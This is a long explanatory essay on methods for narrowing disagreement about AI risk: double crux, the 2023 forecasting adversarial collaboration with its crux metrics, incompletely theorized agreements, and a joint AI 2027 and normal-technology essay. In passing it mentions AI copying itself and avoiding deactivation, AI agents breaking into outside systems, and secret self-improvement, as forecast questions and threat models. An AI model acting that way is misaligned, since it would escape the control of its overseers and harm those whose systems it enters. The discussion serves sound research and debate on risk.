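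However, Bengio and Tegmark weren't there to ask LeCun what he would recommend if companies kept scaling up language models and the models kept improving, and Griffiths ended the interview at that point. Although an interviewer can draw out a concession, an opponent is more likely to see what follows from it.

Moderated conversations also have drawbacks. The people who agree to them are probably more willing than most to listen, which may explain some of the success Narayanan and Kapoor report. Nobody seems to have tested whether readers learn more from an edited conversation than from an exchange of essays. Editing can remove the confused questions and false starts that made the conversation useful to the speakers. A reader with the same confusion may then see the answer but not the question that would have helped him recognize his mistake.

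## Cruxes and adversarial collaboration

LeCun's remark that scaled-up language models would be unsafe gave him and Bengio a narrower question to argue about than whether AI is an existential threat. The question came up by chance, in an interview Bengio took no part in. Other people have deliberately looked for cruxes, which are narrower questions whose answers would change a person's mind about the larger dispute.

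### Double crux

Duncan Sabien described a method called double crux in a post on the forum LessWrong around the start of 2017. He worked at the Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills in workshops. A claim is a crux for a person's belief if changing their mind about the claim would also change their mind about the belief. A double crux is a claim that two people disagree about and that is a crux for both of them. If they can find out whether it is true, one of them should change sides on the original question.

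Suppose Maya thinks the law should make AI companies let outside testers examine a new model before its release, and Tom thinks it shouldn't. Following Sabien's method, they would go through these steps:

1. They pick a disagreement. It can be a difference in confidence as well as a flat contradiction.
2. They make it concrete by defining their terms and choosing a specific case. Maya and Tom settle on whether a company should have to give testers four weeks with its next model.
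3. They each look for their own cruxes and compare them. Maya would drop her proposal if outside testers hardly ever found serious faults that the company had missed. Tom says he opposes it because they hardly ever do.
4. They check the candidate by imagining each answer. Tom pictures a report that lists several serious faults, and notices that he would still oppose the law, because a government could use the testing to hold up companies it dislikes.
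5. They repeat the process. Maya and Tom now have to discuss how a government might abuse the testing. If they had found a double crux, they would have made it their new topic and looked for the cruxes behind it.

If Tom hadn't checked, Maya might have spent an hour collecting examples of faults, only to see him concede them all and keep his view. He wasn't being dishonest. People often give the first good reason that comes to mind, and it may not be the one their view depends on.

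### Why a single crux is rare

Gregory Lewis, a doctor and researcher, objected to the method in a 2017 post called "Contra double crux". He argued that reasonable people usually have many reasons for their views on complicated questions, so giving up one reason makes them a little less confident but doesn't reverse their view. He concluded that a single crux is rare, and that it is even rarer for two opponents to share one.

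For example, suppose a woman starts at even odds and has five independent reasons for a belief, each of which doubles the odds. That puts her at 32 to 1, or 97%. If she gives up one reason, she is at 94%, and if she gives up three, she is at 80%. None of the five is a crux, although her confidence comes entirely from them. Carlsmith's low estimate of AI risk was somewhat like this, since it came from many modest doubts.

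Double crux works better for choices than for beliefs of this kind. Tom has to be for or against a law, so a small change in his confidence can make him switch sides. For a belief, people can loosen the definition of a crux and look for the considerations that would change their confidence most. This is still useful, but it no longer guarantees that one of them will switch sides, and they need some way to tell a large change in confidence from a small one.

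### How to measure a crux

The Forecasting Research Institute uses two measures for this, value of information and value of discrimination. Both start from an ultimate question, U, and a possible crux, C. In the institute's work on AI, U is whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and C is usually something people can check by 2030. Forecasters give probabilities for U, for C, and for U if C happens. The probability of U if C doesn't happen follows from these three.

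Value of information (VOI) is the amount by which a person expects the answer to C to change their own forecast:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U if not C), P(U))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a new probability q is from an old probability p. The institute uses logarithms to base 10:

D(q, p) = q × log(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

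Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the measure with an invented forecaster, Alice. She gives an AI catastrophe a 20% chance, and she gives a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. If that happens, she will raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28%, and if it doesn't, lower it to 15.7%. The two divergences are 0.0080 and 0.0027, so the value of information is 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027, or about 0.0045.

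That number means little by itself, so the researchers divide it by the highest possible score. For Alice, the maximum is about 0.217, the score of a question whose answer would settle whether the catastrophe will happen. Her question about self-copying AI scores about 2% of that. The division matters most for people who start near zero, because they are already almost certain and have little left to learn.

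On average, Alice expects her estimate to stay the same. Weighting her two possible future estimates by their probabilities gives 0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7%, which is the 20% she started with. This is true of anyone whose probabilities are consistent, because a person who expected new evidence to raise their estimate on average would have a reason to raise it today. The value of information is still positive because it counts the size of each possible change regardless of direction, so increases and decreases don't cancel out.

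An important and likely event can still score zero if it wouldn't change a person's forecast. One of the study's questions was whether, by 2030, an AI-controlled robot would be able to assemble a detailed model car from written instructions. A skeptic whom the researchers call Flint thought this 75% likely but gave an AI catastrophe a 1.1% chance whether or not robots could do it, so both divergences were zero. An alarming event can also score close to zero if a person is almost certain it won't happen. The median skeptic's estimate would have risen from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI had killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, but the same skeptic thought this only 0.25% likely. The researchers call such events red flags and list them separately.

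### When two people expect to converge

Value of discrimination (VOD) measures how much closer two people would be after learning the answer. It needs a score for how much they disagree. The researchers use the divergence in both directions, D(a, b) + D(b, a), where a and b are the two people's forecasts. This simplifies to:

disagreement = (a − b) × log(odds of a ÷ odds of b)

The value of discrimination is the disagreement now minus the average disagreement after they learn the answer. The two people usually give C different probabilities, so the average is weighted by a compromise probability, taken from the geometric mean of their odds. A positive result means they should end up closer together, and a negative one further apart.

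The researchers' main example is a pair they call Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, a concerned participant. Their crux is whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being deactivated. Blake gave this a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%. The compromise between the two estimates is 22.2%.

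| | Weight | Blake's estimate of catastrophe | Yael's estimate | Gap in points | Disagreement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 22.2% | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| If they don't | 77.8% | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |
| Average afterward | | | | 21.7 | 0.466 |

The score falls by just over 5%. Rosenberg and colleagues convert this to 1.2 points of the 22.7-percentage-point gap, but they do so by applying a percentage from a logarithmic scale to a gap measured in percentage points. A weighted average of the percentage-point gaps shrinks by about one point, or 4.5%.

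Yael, like Alice, expects her estimate to stay the same on average. The gap narrows in this calculation only because the compromise probability of the discovery is lower than hers. If she and Blake had given the discovery the same probability, the average gap in percentage points could not have shrunk. To converge in this sense, two people need a question on which they already make different predictions. Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding one before they settled on the Mathematical Olympiad.

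### The 2023 experiment

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree show that they can describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would move each side toward the other. The institute ran its collaboration on AI risk in April and May 2023. The year before, it had held a larger forecasting tournament in which the median AI expert gave human extinction from AI by 2100 a 3% chance and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly encountered the arguments, so the institute designed the new project to give a small group more time.

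The researchers chose 11 skeptics who had put the risk of extinction below 1% in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the researchers expected each to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, had recommended or approved them.

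The skeptics prepared by reading a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy on why this may be humanity's most important century. Over eight weeks, the participants wrote forecasts and argued about them on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with a member of the other group, in which the two summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes. Moderators led about 35 of these calls and stepped in on the forum when a discussion turned hostile. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

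| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, while five skeptics raised theirs and four lowered them. Three of the six concerned participants said they lowered their estimates because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, so even the small convergence in the medians was partly a result of that news.

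The study defined catastrophe very strictly, as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with the population under one million or the world economy under $1 trillion. The researchers also asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. The concerned group's median was 32% and the skeptics' was 1%. The gap was therefore about thirtyfold under the milder definition, compared with more than a hundredfold under the strict one, so the strict wording explains only part of it.

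Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement:

- The groups had not engaged with each other enough, or did not understand each other's arguments.
- They expected different things to happen by 2030.
- They expected different things to happen in the longer term.
- They disagreed about matters that go beyond AI, such as which kinds of evidence to trust.

They reject lack of engagement as the main cause, because the participants spent a long time on the project and summarized each other's arguments fairly well. They call the evidence against this explanation "moderate" in their executive summary and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems more accurate, since the concerned participants spent less than half as much time as the skeptics.

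### What would change each group's mind by 2030

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The researchers turned the best into 33 questions that participants spent about ten minutes on, and four that they spent about an hour on. This table shows some of these questions. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row may not be consistent with one another.

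| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of the event | Concerned: risk if it happens / if not | Skeptics: chance of the event | Skeptics: risk if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
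| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| Top superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% / 25% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
| The US economy grows by an average of 4% a year or more | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

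The question about evaluators was the best at reducing disagreement. Counting its short and long versions together, it would reduce disagreement more than any other question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant. But it would remove only about 5% of the disagreement for the median pair.

Both groups thought evaluators probably wouldn't find these abilities, so most of the expected convergence comes from the concerned group worrying slightly less if nothing is found. If evaluators did find them, the skeptics would worry more, but the concerned group was divided. Some of its members thought the discovery would mean less time to prepare, while others thought it would be reassuring that evaluators had caught the problem.

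Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group would become much less worried if well-known alignment researchers did, while the median skeptic's view wouldn't change. Rosenberg and colleagues don't think this is mere deference. If people whose reasoning a forecaster trusts have changed their minds by 2030, they have probably seen evidence that would also convince the forecaster. But this only brings people closer together if they trust the same experts. Resolving the question about alignment researchers would increase the median pair's disagreement by about 10%, more than any other question.

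The participants learned very little from popular topics of debate, such as economic growth over the next few years. They were also asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. The concerned group's median estimate was 43% and the skeptics' was 2%, and the two groups' ranges didn't overlap. But the participants disagreed about how such growth would affect the chance of a catastrophe. Ten thought it would make one more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some reasoned that an AI powerful enough to transform the economy would be dangerous, and others that if AI was doing so much useful work, people must have learned to control it. Finding out whether such growth happens would therefore not settle their disagreement about the danger.

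### Agreement over a thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes that AI might cause over a much longer period, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10.

| When at least one of these outcomes happens | Concerned group | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
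| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

The chance of at least one bad outcome within a thousand years was thus 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics. Both groups also thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% and 90%. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the skeptics by 2450. The skeptics expected some important tasks to need humans for a long time, and robots to lag behind software. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI but not use it widely, while the concerned group gave it 4%.

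The two groups came closest to agreeing here, but part of the agreement comes from adding different outcomes together. On the narrower question of whether AI will deliberately cause human extinction by 2100, their median estimates were 12% and 0.02%. Both groups can believe AI has a substantial chance of causing serious trouble someday while disagreeing about what kind of trouble, or whether it is likely to come within the lifetime of anyone alive today.

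The gap may also exaggerate how much they disagree about policy. Several skeptics said their own estimates were worryingly high. One argued that governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity in the same way as to a 25% chance. Someone who accepts this can act without first settling the probability, but may still have to decide how much the response should cost.

### Which arguments each group trusted

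Many of the disagreements stemmed from assumptions about the world rather than about AI. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and rarely follows anyone's theory. Members of the concerned group often started from the history of species, in which the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans on a new continent, has often led to the extinction of others. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim is that AI will wipe out humanity or that humanity will survive alongside something smarter.

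The concerned group was also more willing to rely on arguments with several theoretical steps. The skeptics usually accepted that such an argument showed a danger was possible, but wanted real examples before calling it likely. One skeptic, whom the researchers call Gus, said he had learned at college to be very suspicious of thought experiments. Rosenberg and colleagues don't know why the groups differ on this, but mention training, personality and social incentives as possible causes.

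By Bayes' rule, a skeptic at 0.12% would reach 20% only after seeing evidence about 208 times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. That evidence would raise the odds from 0.0012:1 to 0.25:1, which means doubling them almost eight times.

For comparison, the evaluators' discovery would raise the median skeptic's estimate from 0.1% to 1%, which multiplies the odds by about ten. Two independent discoveries of that strength would raise an estimate from 0.12% to about 11%. No single event observable by 2030 is likely to cause a shift that large. A skeptic at 0.1% also can't expect a large increase without contradicting herself. If she thought there was more than a 10% chance that her estimate would rise above 1%, it would already have to be above 0.1%.

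The factor of 208 measures how far apart the two groups were, and much of that distance comes from their different starting points. It doesn't measure stubbornness, since a concerned participant would need equally strong evidence in the other direction to go from 20% to 0.12%.

### Objections to the experiment

With only 11 people in each group, a few unusual answers can change a ranking. The researchers found that many of the cruxes were not reliably better than others, and that members of the same group often disagreed about them. The forecasts were also unstable. The concerned participants estimated how likely a catastrophe would be if AI killed people in two separate events. Their median estimate was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question, and 17% on the version they spent an hour on. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* contains the code and each participant's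 forecasts, so readers can repeat the analysis.

Recruitment is a bigger problem for drawing conclusions about AI from the result. The researchers selected people because they disagreed strongly, so the participants can't show how far apart forecasters are in general. Open Philanthropy, which funded the project and helped choose the concerned group, also had a part in the wording, under which a panel of researchers it employed would settle any dispute over whether AI had caused a catastrophe. This probably didn't change many forecasts, but a skeptic might reasonably have preferred a different judge.

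The preparation was also lopsided. The skeptics read about AI risk and could attend three question-and-answer sessions with experts on it. The report describes no equivalent reading for the concerned group, such as material on the history of slow technological change. The experiment was therefore a better test of whether the case for concern persuades skeptics than of whether the skeptics' case reassures people who are worried.

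Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's overview on the Effective Altruism Forum argued about who has the burden of proof. One suggested that the concerned group had to rely on long arguments because AI has never wiped anyone out. A skeptic can point to that history, while someone who expects a break with it has to explain why it will happen.

Another reader agreed with this explanation but thought it didn't help the concerned group, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong, however good the reason for making them. He thought that failing to convince careful people with good forecasting records was a strong sign that such an argument was weak. He added that people who work on AI safety may be biased, because they would be among the most important people in history if they were right.

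A participant in the study replied that the skeptics' records came mostly from geopolitical questions that resolved within months, and that several members of the concerned group had records as good or better. Others pointed out that the researchers had chosen the skeptics for their skepticism. The reader answered that the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had not been chosen that way, and they hadn't changed their forecasts much either. One of the two experts among the skeptics thought the result still carried some information, because the skeptics could have found flaws in their early thinking and raised their forecasts by a few points.

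That seems right, but the result doesn't show which group is wrong. The concerned group also spent weeks with capable opponents and kept most of its original view. If failing to persuade counts against an argument, it counts against the skeptics' arguments too, though perhaps less, because the skeptics claim less.

*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) is a peer-reviewed article about the experiment, published in *Risk Analysis* (volume 45, issue 12). Its subtitle mentions only the "limits" of adversarial collaboration, while the original report's subtitle mentioned its "potential and pitfalls".

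### What has happened since

In 2025, the institute scored the short-term questions from the 2022 tournament. All 11 skeptics had taken part in that tournament. On four questions about AI, including scores on a mathematics test and a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, the experts had given an average probability of about 25% to what happened, and the superforecasters about 10%. The median expert had expected AI to reach the gold medal in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2035, but AI reached it in 2025.

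Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. Across all topics, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the more accurate forecasters did not have systematically higher or lower estimates of existential risk. The four questions about AI are also weak evidence, since one surprise about the speed of progress could explain the errors on all of them.

Fast progress since 2023 did not necessarily bring the two groups closer together. The participants had said in advance that AI coding ability or success at new mathematical problems would barely change the median skeptic's estimate. Only asking them again would test their answers, and people may not react as they predicted. For instance, concerned participants had expected new AI policies to make little difference to their views, but some lowered their estimates that spring because policymakers were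 paying attention.

The institute now also runs a regular survey of AI experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports on a round held in April and May. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI, under which AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel's median forecast was an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If they did, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

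So superforecasters are no longer the group that expects AGI later, at least by this measure. They may still not share the concerned group's fears, because the skeptics of 2023 already expected very capable AI within the century and disagreed with that group about what it would do. LEAP's experts are also a different and broader group than the 11 concerned participants.

Forecasts of what a panel will say are easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute had described the results of an earlier LEAP question as the probability of a rapid-progress scenario, but the question asked what share of panelists would later choose that scenario as the closest match to what had happened. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected the wording after criticism, and its report now says the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose that scenario. A person could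 be certain that rapid progress won't happen and still expect 23% of the panel to say that it had.

Nobody seems to have formally judged the crux about evaluators, which remains open until December 31, 2030. Companies disclosed several incidents in 2026 in which AI agents broke into outside systems, but the question requires an evaluator to conclude that AI has all three abilities.

The two groups may well disagree about the evaluators' eventual verdict. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on LessWrong asked what avoiding deactivation means. It could mean that an AI pays several cloud companies to run copies of itself, so that another copy can start whenever someone shuts one down. It could also mean that the AI breaks into secure private computing centers and runs there, which the reader thought would take a team of human engineers. A skeptic could accept that evaluators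 had found the easier ability but say that only the harder one matters.

One participant, whom the researchers call James, had already pointed out in 2023 that an AI might only barely pass the test, that it might never use the abilities it had, and that a positive result would probably lead people to improve their safeguards. These points are reasonable, and because he made them before the result, nobody can accuse him of inventing them afterward. But they also mean that a positive result would affect him less than the researchers might have hoped.

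### Help from AI and shared indicators

Rosenberg and colleagues wondered whether future collaborations would do better with fewer participants and more support, such as teams of researchers to help each side. AI might provide some of that support. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues applied the idea to a dispute in psychology about how much members of minority groups stand out to observers. Their coauthors include Philip Tetlock, a forecasting researcher who helped run the 2023 experiment.

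Psychologists who disagree can design an experiment together and run it on volunteers. People who disagree about an AI catastrophe in 2100 can't do that, so using AI to help design a study would solve only part of their problem. They might also disagree about whether to trust the AI, since a participant who is worried about AI may hesitate to let it frame a debate about whether AI systems are trustworthy.

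Another approach is for people to agree on which indicators to watch, even if they disagree about what those indicators will show. Steve Newman, who wrote *Lab vs. Life*, co-founded the Golden Gate Institute for AI, a nonprofit that has worked on such indicators. In early 2025 he sketched a fast and a slow path to AGI and looked for signs that would distinguish them early. He suggested watching whether progress in AI reasoning was spreading beyond fields such as mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check, and whether people had begun to give AI longer and less structured work.

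Such a list is easier to agree on than a forecast because nobody has to give a probability. But it leaves people free to interpret the results afterward, as Hanson and Yudkowsky did with AlphaGo Zero, unless they add conditional forecasts like those in the 2023 experiment.

Narayanan and Kapoor would probably refuse to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, but they could still take part. Like Tom, they could name a policy they now oppose and say what testers would have to find before they supported it.

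## Joint statements by people who disagree on the premises

A joint statement lists what people already agree on, whereas a search for a crux tries to find the question that divides them. The signers can agree for different reasons. Maya might want a law requiring outside testers to examine new AI models because she fears that one will escape human control. A colleague might want the same law because untested hiring software turns down qualified women. They could campaign for it together without either accepting the other's premise.

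### Agreement without a shared theory

In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) argued that judges who disagree about justice itself can still decide cases together by reaching "incompletely theorized agreements". They agree on who wins and a narrow reason for it, but leave the deeper theory open. Legislators often do the same. One may vote to protect an endangered species because he thinks people have a duty to nature, another because the species keeps an ecosystem stable, and another because it might yield a medicine.

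One of his examples is the US Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for criminal punishment. Some people urged them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, but the members disagreed on the ranking. Others urged them to choose the sentences that would best deter crime, but nobody had the evidence to do that in detail. The commission gave up on finding a theory of punishment and based its guidelines mainly on the average sentences judges had already given.

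The term also covers people who share a principle and disagree about what it requires, as when people who all condemn murder argue about abortion. But Sunstein (1995), in the law review article *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, is mostly interested in agreement on particulars. He observes that people who disagree about an abstraction can move to something more specific. One advantage is that the losers in a case lose only that case, since the court hasn't rejected their whole view of justice. He also warns that agreement doesn't make a decision right. The commission's averages, for instance, may have preserved the prejudices of earlier judges.

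Judges have to reach a decision, though, and nobody has to sign a statement about AI. Someone who dislikes the company can stay away.

### Present harms and catastrophe

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed agreements of this kind between people concerned with AI's present harms and people concerned with long-term catastrophe. Charlotte Stix coordinated the European Commission's expert group on AI at the time, and Matthijs Maas worked at a Cambridge center that studies existential risk. They thought such an agreement made sense when people were unlikely to settle their disagreement soon and a practical problem couldn't wait.

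Stix and Maas argue that experts who quarrel in public lose influence over policy. In 2003 a dispute between the nanotechnology pioneers Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley left the public with a caricature of their field. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems, by contrast, kept to a few concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the arms control treaty of 1972. These cases illustrate the argument but can't establish it, because Stix and Maas discuss only three and many other things affected each outcome.

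Stix and Maas's clearest AI example is a limit on technology that steers what people believe. People who worry about present harms may want it because companies already use personal data to nudge customers, while those who take a longer view may fear that one generation will use advanced AI to impose its values on all later ones. Stix and Maas also suggest cooperation on military AI, disinformation, and how researchers publish work that others could misuse.

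They warn that an agreement may break down unexpectedly because the parties never worked out which future cases it covers. It may also end debate too early, when more discussion would have led both sides to prefer a different policy. A carelessly written agreement may contain only a vague principle, such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", that commits nobody to anything. They recommend agreeing on something concrete instead, such as certificates for products that pass specified safety tests.

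Many people with the present-harms view had a more basic objection to working together. *Big bang, low bar* quotes an editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms, a joint campaign about both would work against its own aim of addressing present harms.

### Whether catastrophe stories distract people

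Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Most participants were American, and 1,500 were British. Some read five news headlines, with short introductions, about catastrophic risks from AI. Others read about its immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' texts would differ in content but not tone.

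Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how large their impact would be. Headlines about catastrophe raised ratings of AI's ability to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. This table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation. A dash means the experiment did not use that scale.

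| Rating of immediate harms | First experiment (3,000 people) | Second (3,000) | Third (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Capability, 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they corrected for the chance that some would look true by luck. After the correction, only the increase of 0.18 was statistically significant. The drop of 0.42, the only result that supports the critics, narrowly missed significance, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051 against the usual threshold of 0.05. The larger third experiment didn't reproduce it. Participants in that experiment considered immediate harms more likely than catastrophic ones, whichever headlines they had read.

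*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* takes the study to show that the claim about distraction "simply is not true". Emma Hoes says more cautiously in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically reduce alertness to present problems.

The experiments don't address much of the present-harms objection. People with this view also worry about legislators, funders and editors, who have limited time, money and space. A survey participant can rate both dangers at nine out of ten, but a legislator with time for one bill has to choose. Reading five headlines is also very different from following the news for years. A survey of the public also can't test some critics' claim that talk of extinction suits the AI companies because it turns attention away from what their products do now.

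Campaigners may have a practical reason to talk about present harms even if they worry more about catastrophe. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public engagement. They tested messages on 1,063 people and say that people become more concerned about AI when they hear about its effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. The lead authors work for an advocacy group, so an independent replication would be useful. A campaigner who took their advice would gain allies with different reasons from his own, which is what an incompletely theorized agreement allows. But those allies might feel used if he hid his main reason.

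### How the Common Ground essay came about

On November 12, 2025, Asterisk published a joint essay by the *AI 2027* and normal-technology groups. The essay came out of a two-day workshop that July at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Attendees included Sayash Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team, and Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher. They tried to find questions about the near future on which people strongly disagreed, and were surprised when they couldn't.

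Carlini brought the wider group together and wrote a first draft from his conversations with its members. Kapoor, Narayanan, Larsen, Kokotajlo and Lifland then rewrote and edited it several times, until they were satisfied that it represented their views. Each side could change any sentence. By contrast, Steve Newman had shown Kapoor and Narayanan his summary of their normal-technology view but kept responsibility for the text.

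The essay makes eleven points. It presents the first five as predictions and the rest as common ground on policy, although the sixth is mainly a judgment about the present.

| Point | Kind | What the authors still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Before strong AGI, AI is a normal technology | Prediction | Whether it stops being normal somewhat earlier |
| 2. Strong AGI developed and deployed soon would not be normal | Conditional prediction | Whether this will happen |
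| 3. Most existing benchmarks will probably saturate soon | Prediction | How much the scores reveal about real work |
| 4. AI may still fail at everyday tasks, and strong AGI may not arrive this decade | Prediction | How long the failures will last |
| 5. AI will be at least as important as the internet | Prediction | Whether something far more important will quickly follow |
| 6. Alignment is unsolved | Judgment about the present | Whether other controls would work on superhuman AI |
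| 7. AI must not control critical systems | Policy | Whether it might safely do so later |
| 8. Transparency, audits and reporting are beneficial | Policy | Nothing stated |
| 9. Governments need the expertise to follow AI | Policy | Nothing stated |
| 10. The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | Value judgment | Nothing stated |
| 11. A secret, very rapid improvement in AI would be bad, and governments should watch for it | Conditional judgment and policy | Whether self-improvement could cause one |

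The three points without a stated dispute are all in the second half, which fits Sunstein's idea that people agree more easily on what to do than on why. They also leave a lot open. For example, one is that independent auditors should evaluate AI systems during training and afterward, but it doesn't specify who would appoint the auditors or what should happen to a company that fails.

### Definitions, conditions and footnotes

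Much of the agreement in the essay depends on its definition of strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do. When a weaker system automates one task, the person who did it can usually move to another. Strong AGI could, by definition, do the new task as well, so people would not have that way out. Once both sides accept this definition, they can agree that AI is normal before strong AGI and would not be normal afterward. The remaining question is whether and when strong AGI will arrive.

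The second point commits Narayanan and Kapoor to saying that the normal-technology view has failed or is no longer useful if people develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, so it is more than a play on words. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they had told readers that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change their opinion of the thesis, but the joint essay names an outcome that should.

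They keep two qualifications. They think any kind of AGI is a property of a system together with its environment, so a company couldn't create it in a laboratory just by making language models larger. They also say their framework might still be useful if strong AGI arrived slowly.

The two groups disagree about whether recursive self-improvement could cause an explosion of new abilities, but they can agree that one that happened in secret would be dangerous, because nobody outside the company could oversee it.

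Some important disagreements are in the footnotes. The heading of the seventh point says that AIs "must not make important decisions or control critical systems", but the text below it is about current AI. In a footnote, the *AI 2027* authors say that it may make sense to hand over important decisions one day, once the systems have been rigorously proven to be aligned or adequately controlled. Anyone who reads only the headings will think they rule this out forever. Careful readers are less likely to be surprised if the agreement breaks down, because the footnotes show in advance where it ends.

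Alignment is a likely source of later disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it helpful but rely more on other ways of controlling AI. *AI 2027* accepts this for weak systems but expects those other controls to fail as AI becomes superhuman. Both sides can currently recommend funding alignment research and control, but if money became short, they would probably recommend different cuts.

### What has happened to the predictions

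The authors thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would match or beat the best humans on every benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. They said even the third version of ARC-AGI, the puzzle series François Chollet started, might saturate. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the series, released that version in March 2026. People could solve every environment in it, while the best AI system scored about 0.5%.

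In September 2026 the foundation reported two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, and 99.9% with software that used features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's working memory. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison with other systems. By that measure the test has not saturated, but it is much closer to saturation than it was six months earlier.

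Scores on SWE-bench Verified, the coding test that also appeared in the *AI 2027* scenario, have become hard to interpret. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that AI systems often failed. At least 59% of those problems had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, and leading systems had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems. A system may therefore lose points because of faulty tests or gain them because it has memorized the answers.

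The prediction about benchmarks still looks mostly right, since high scores have not led to mass unemployment so far. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found no effect on overall employment in the early evidence, but some signs of falling demand for people starting out in exposed occupations such as writing. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that a benchmark reveals little about a job, but *AI 2027* didn't predict mass unemployment by now either.

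The first point is now in more doubt. The authors predicted that before strong AGI, AI would mostly function as a tool and would not be able to operate on its own for long periods. In May 2026, evaluators at METR recorded that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview could complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. The 16 hours refers to the person's time, not how long the AI worked, and METR says its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The authors also didn't say how long a "long" period is.

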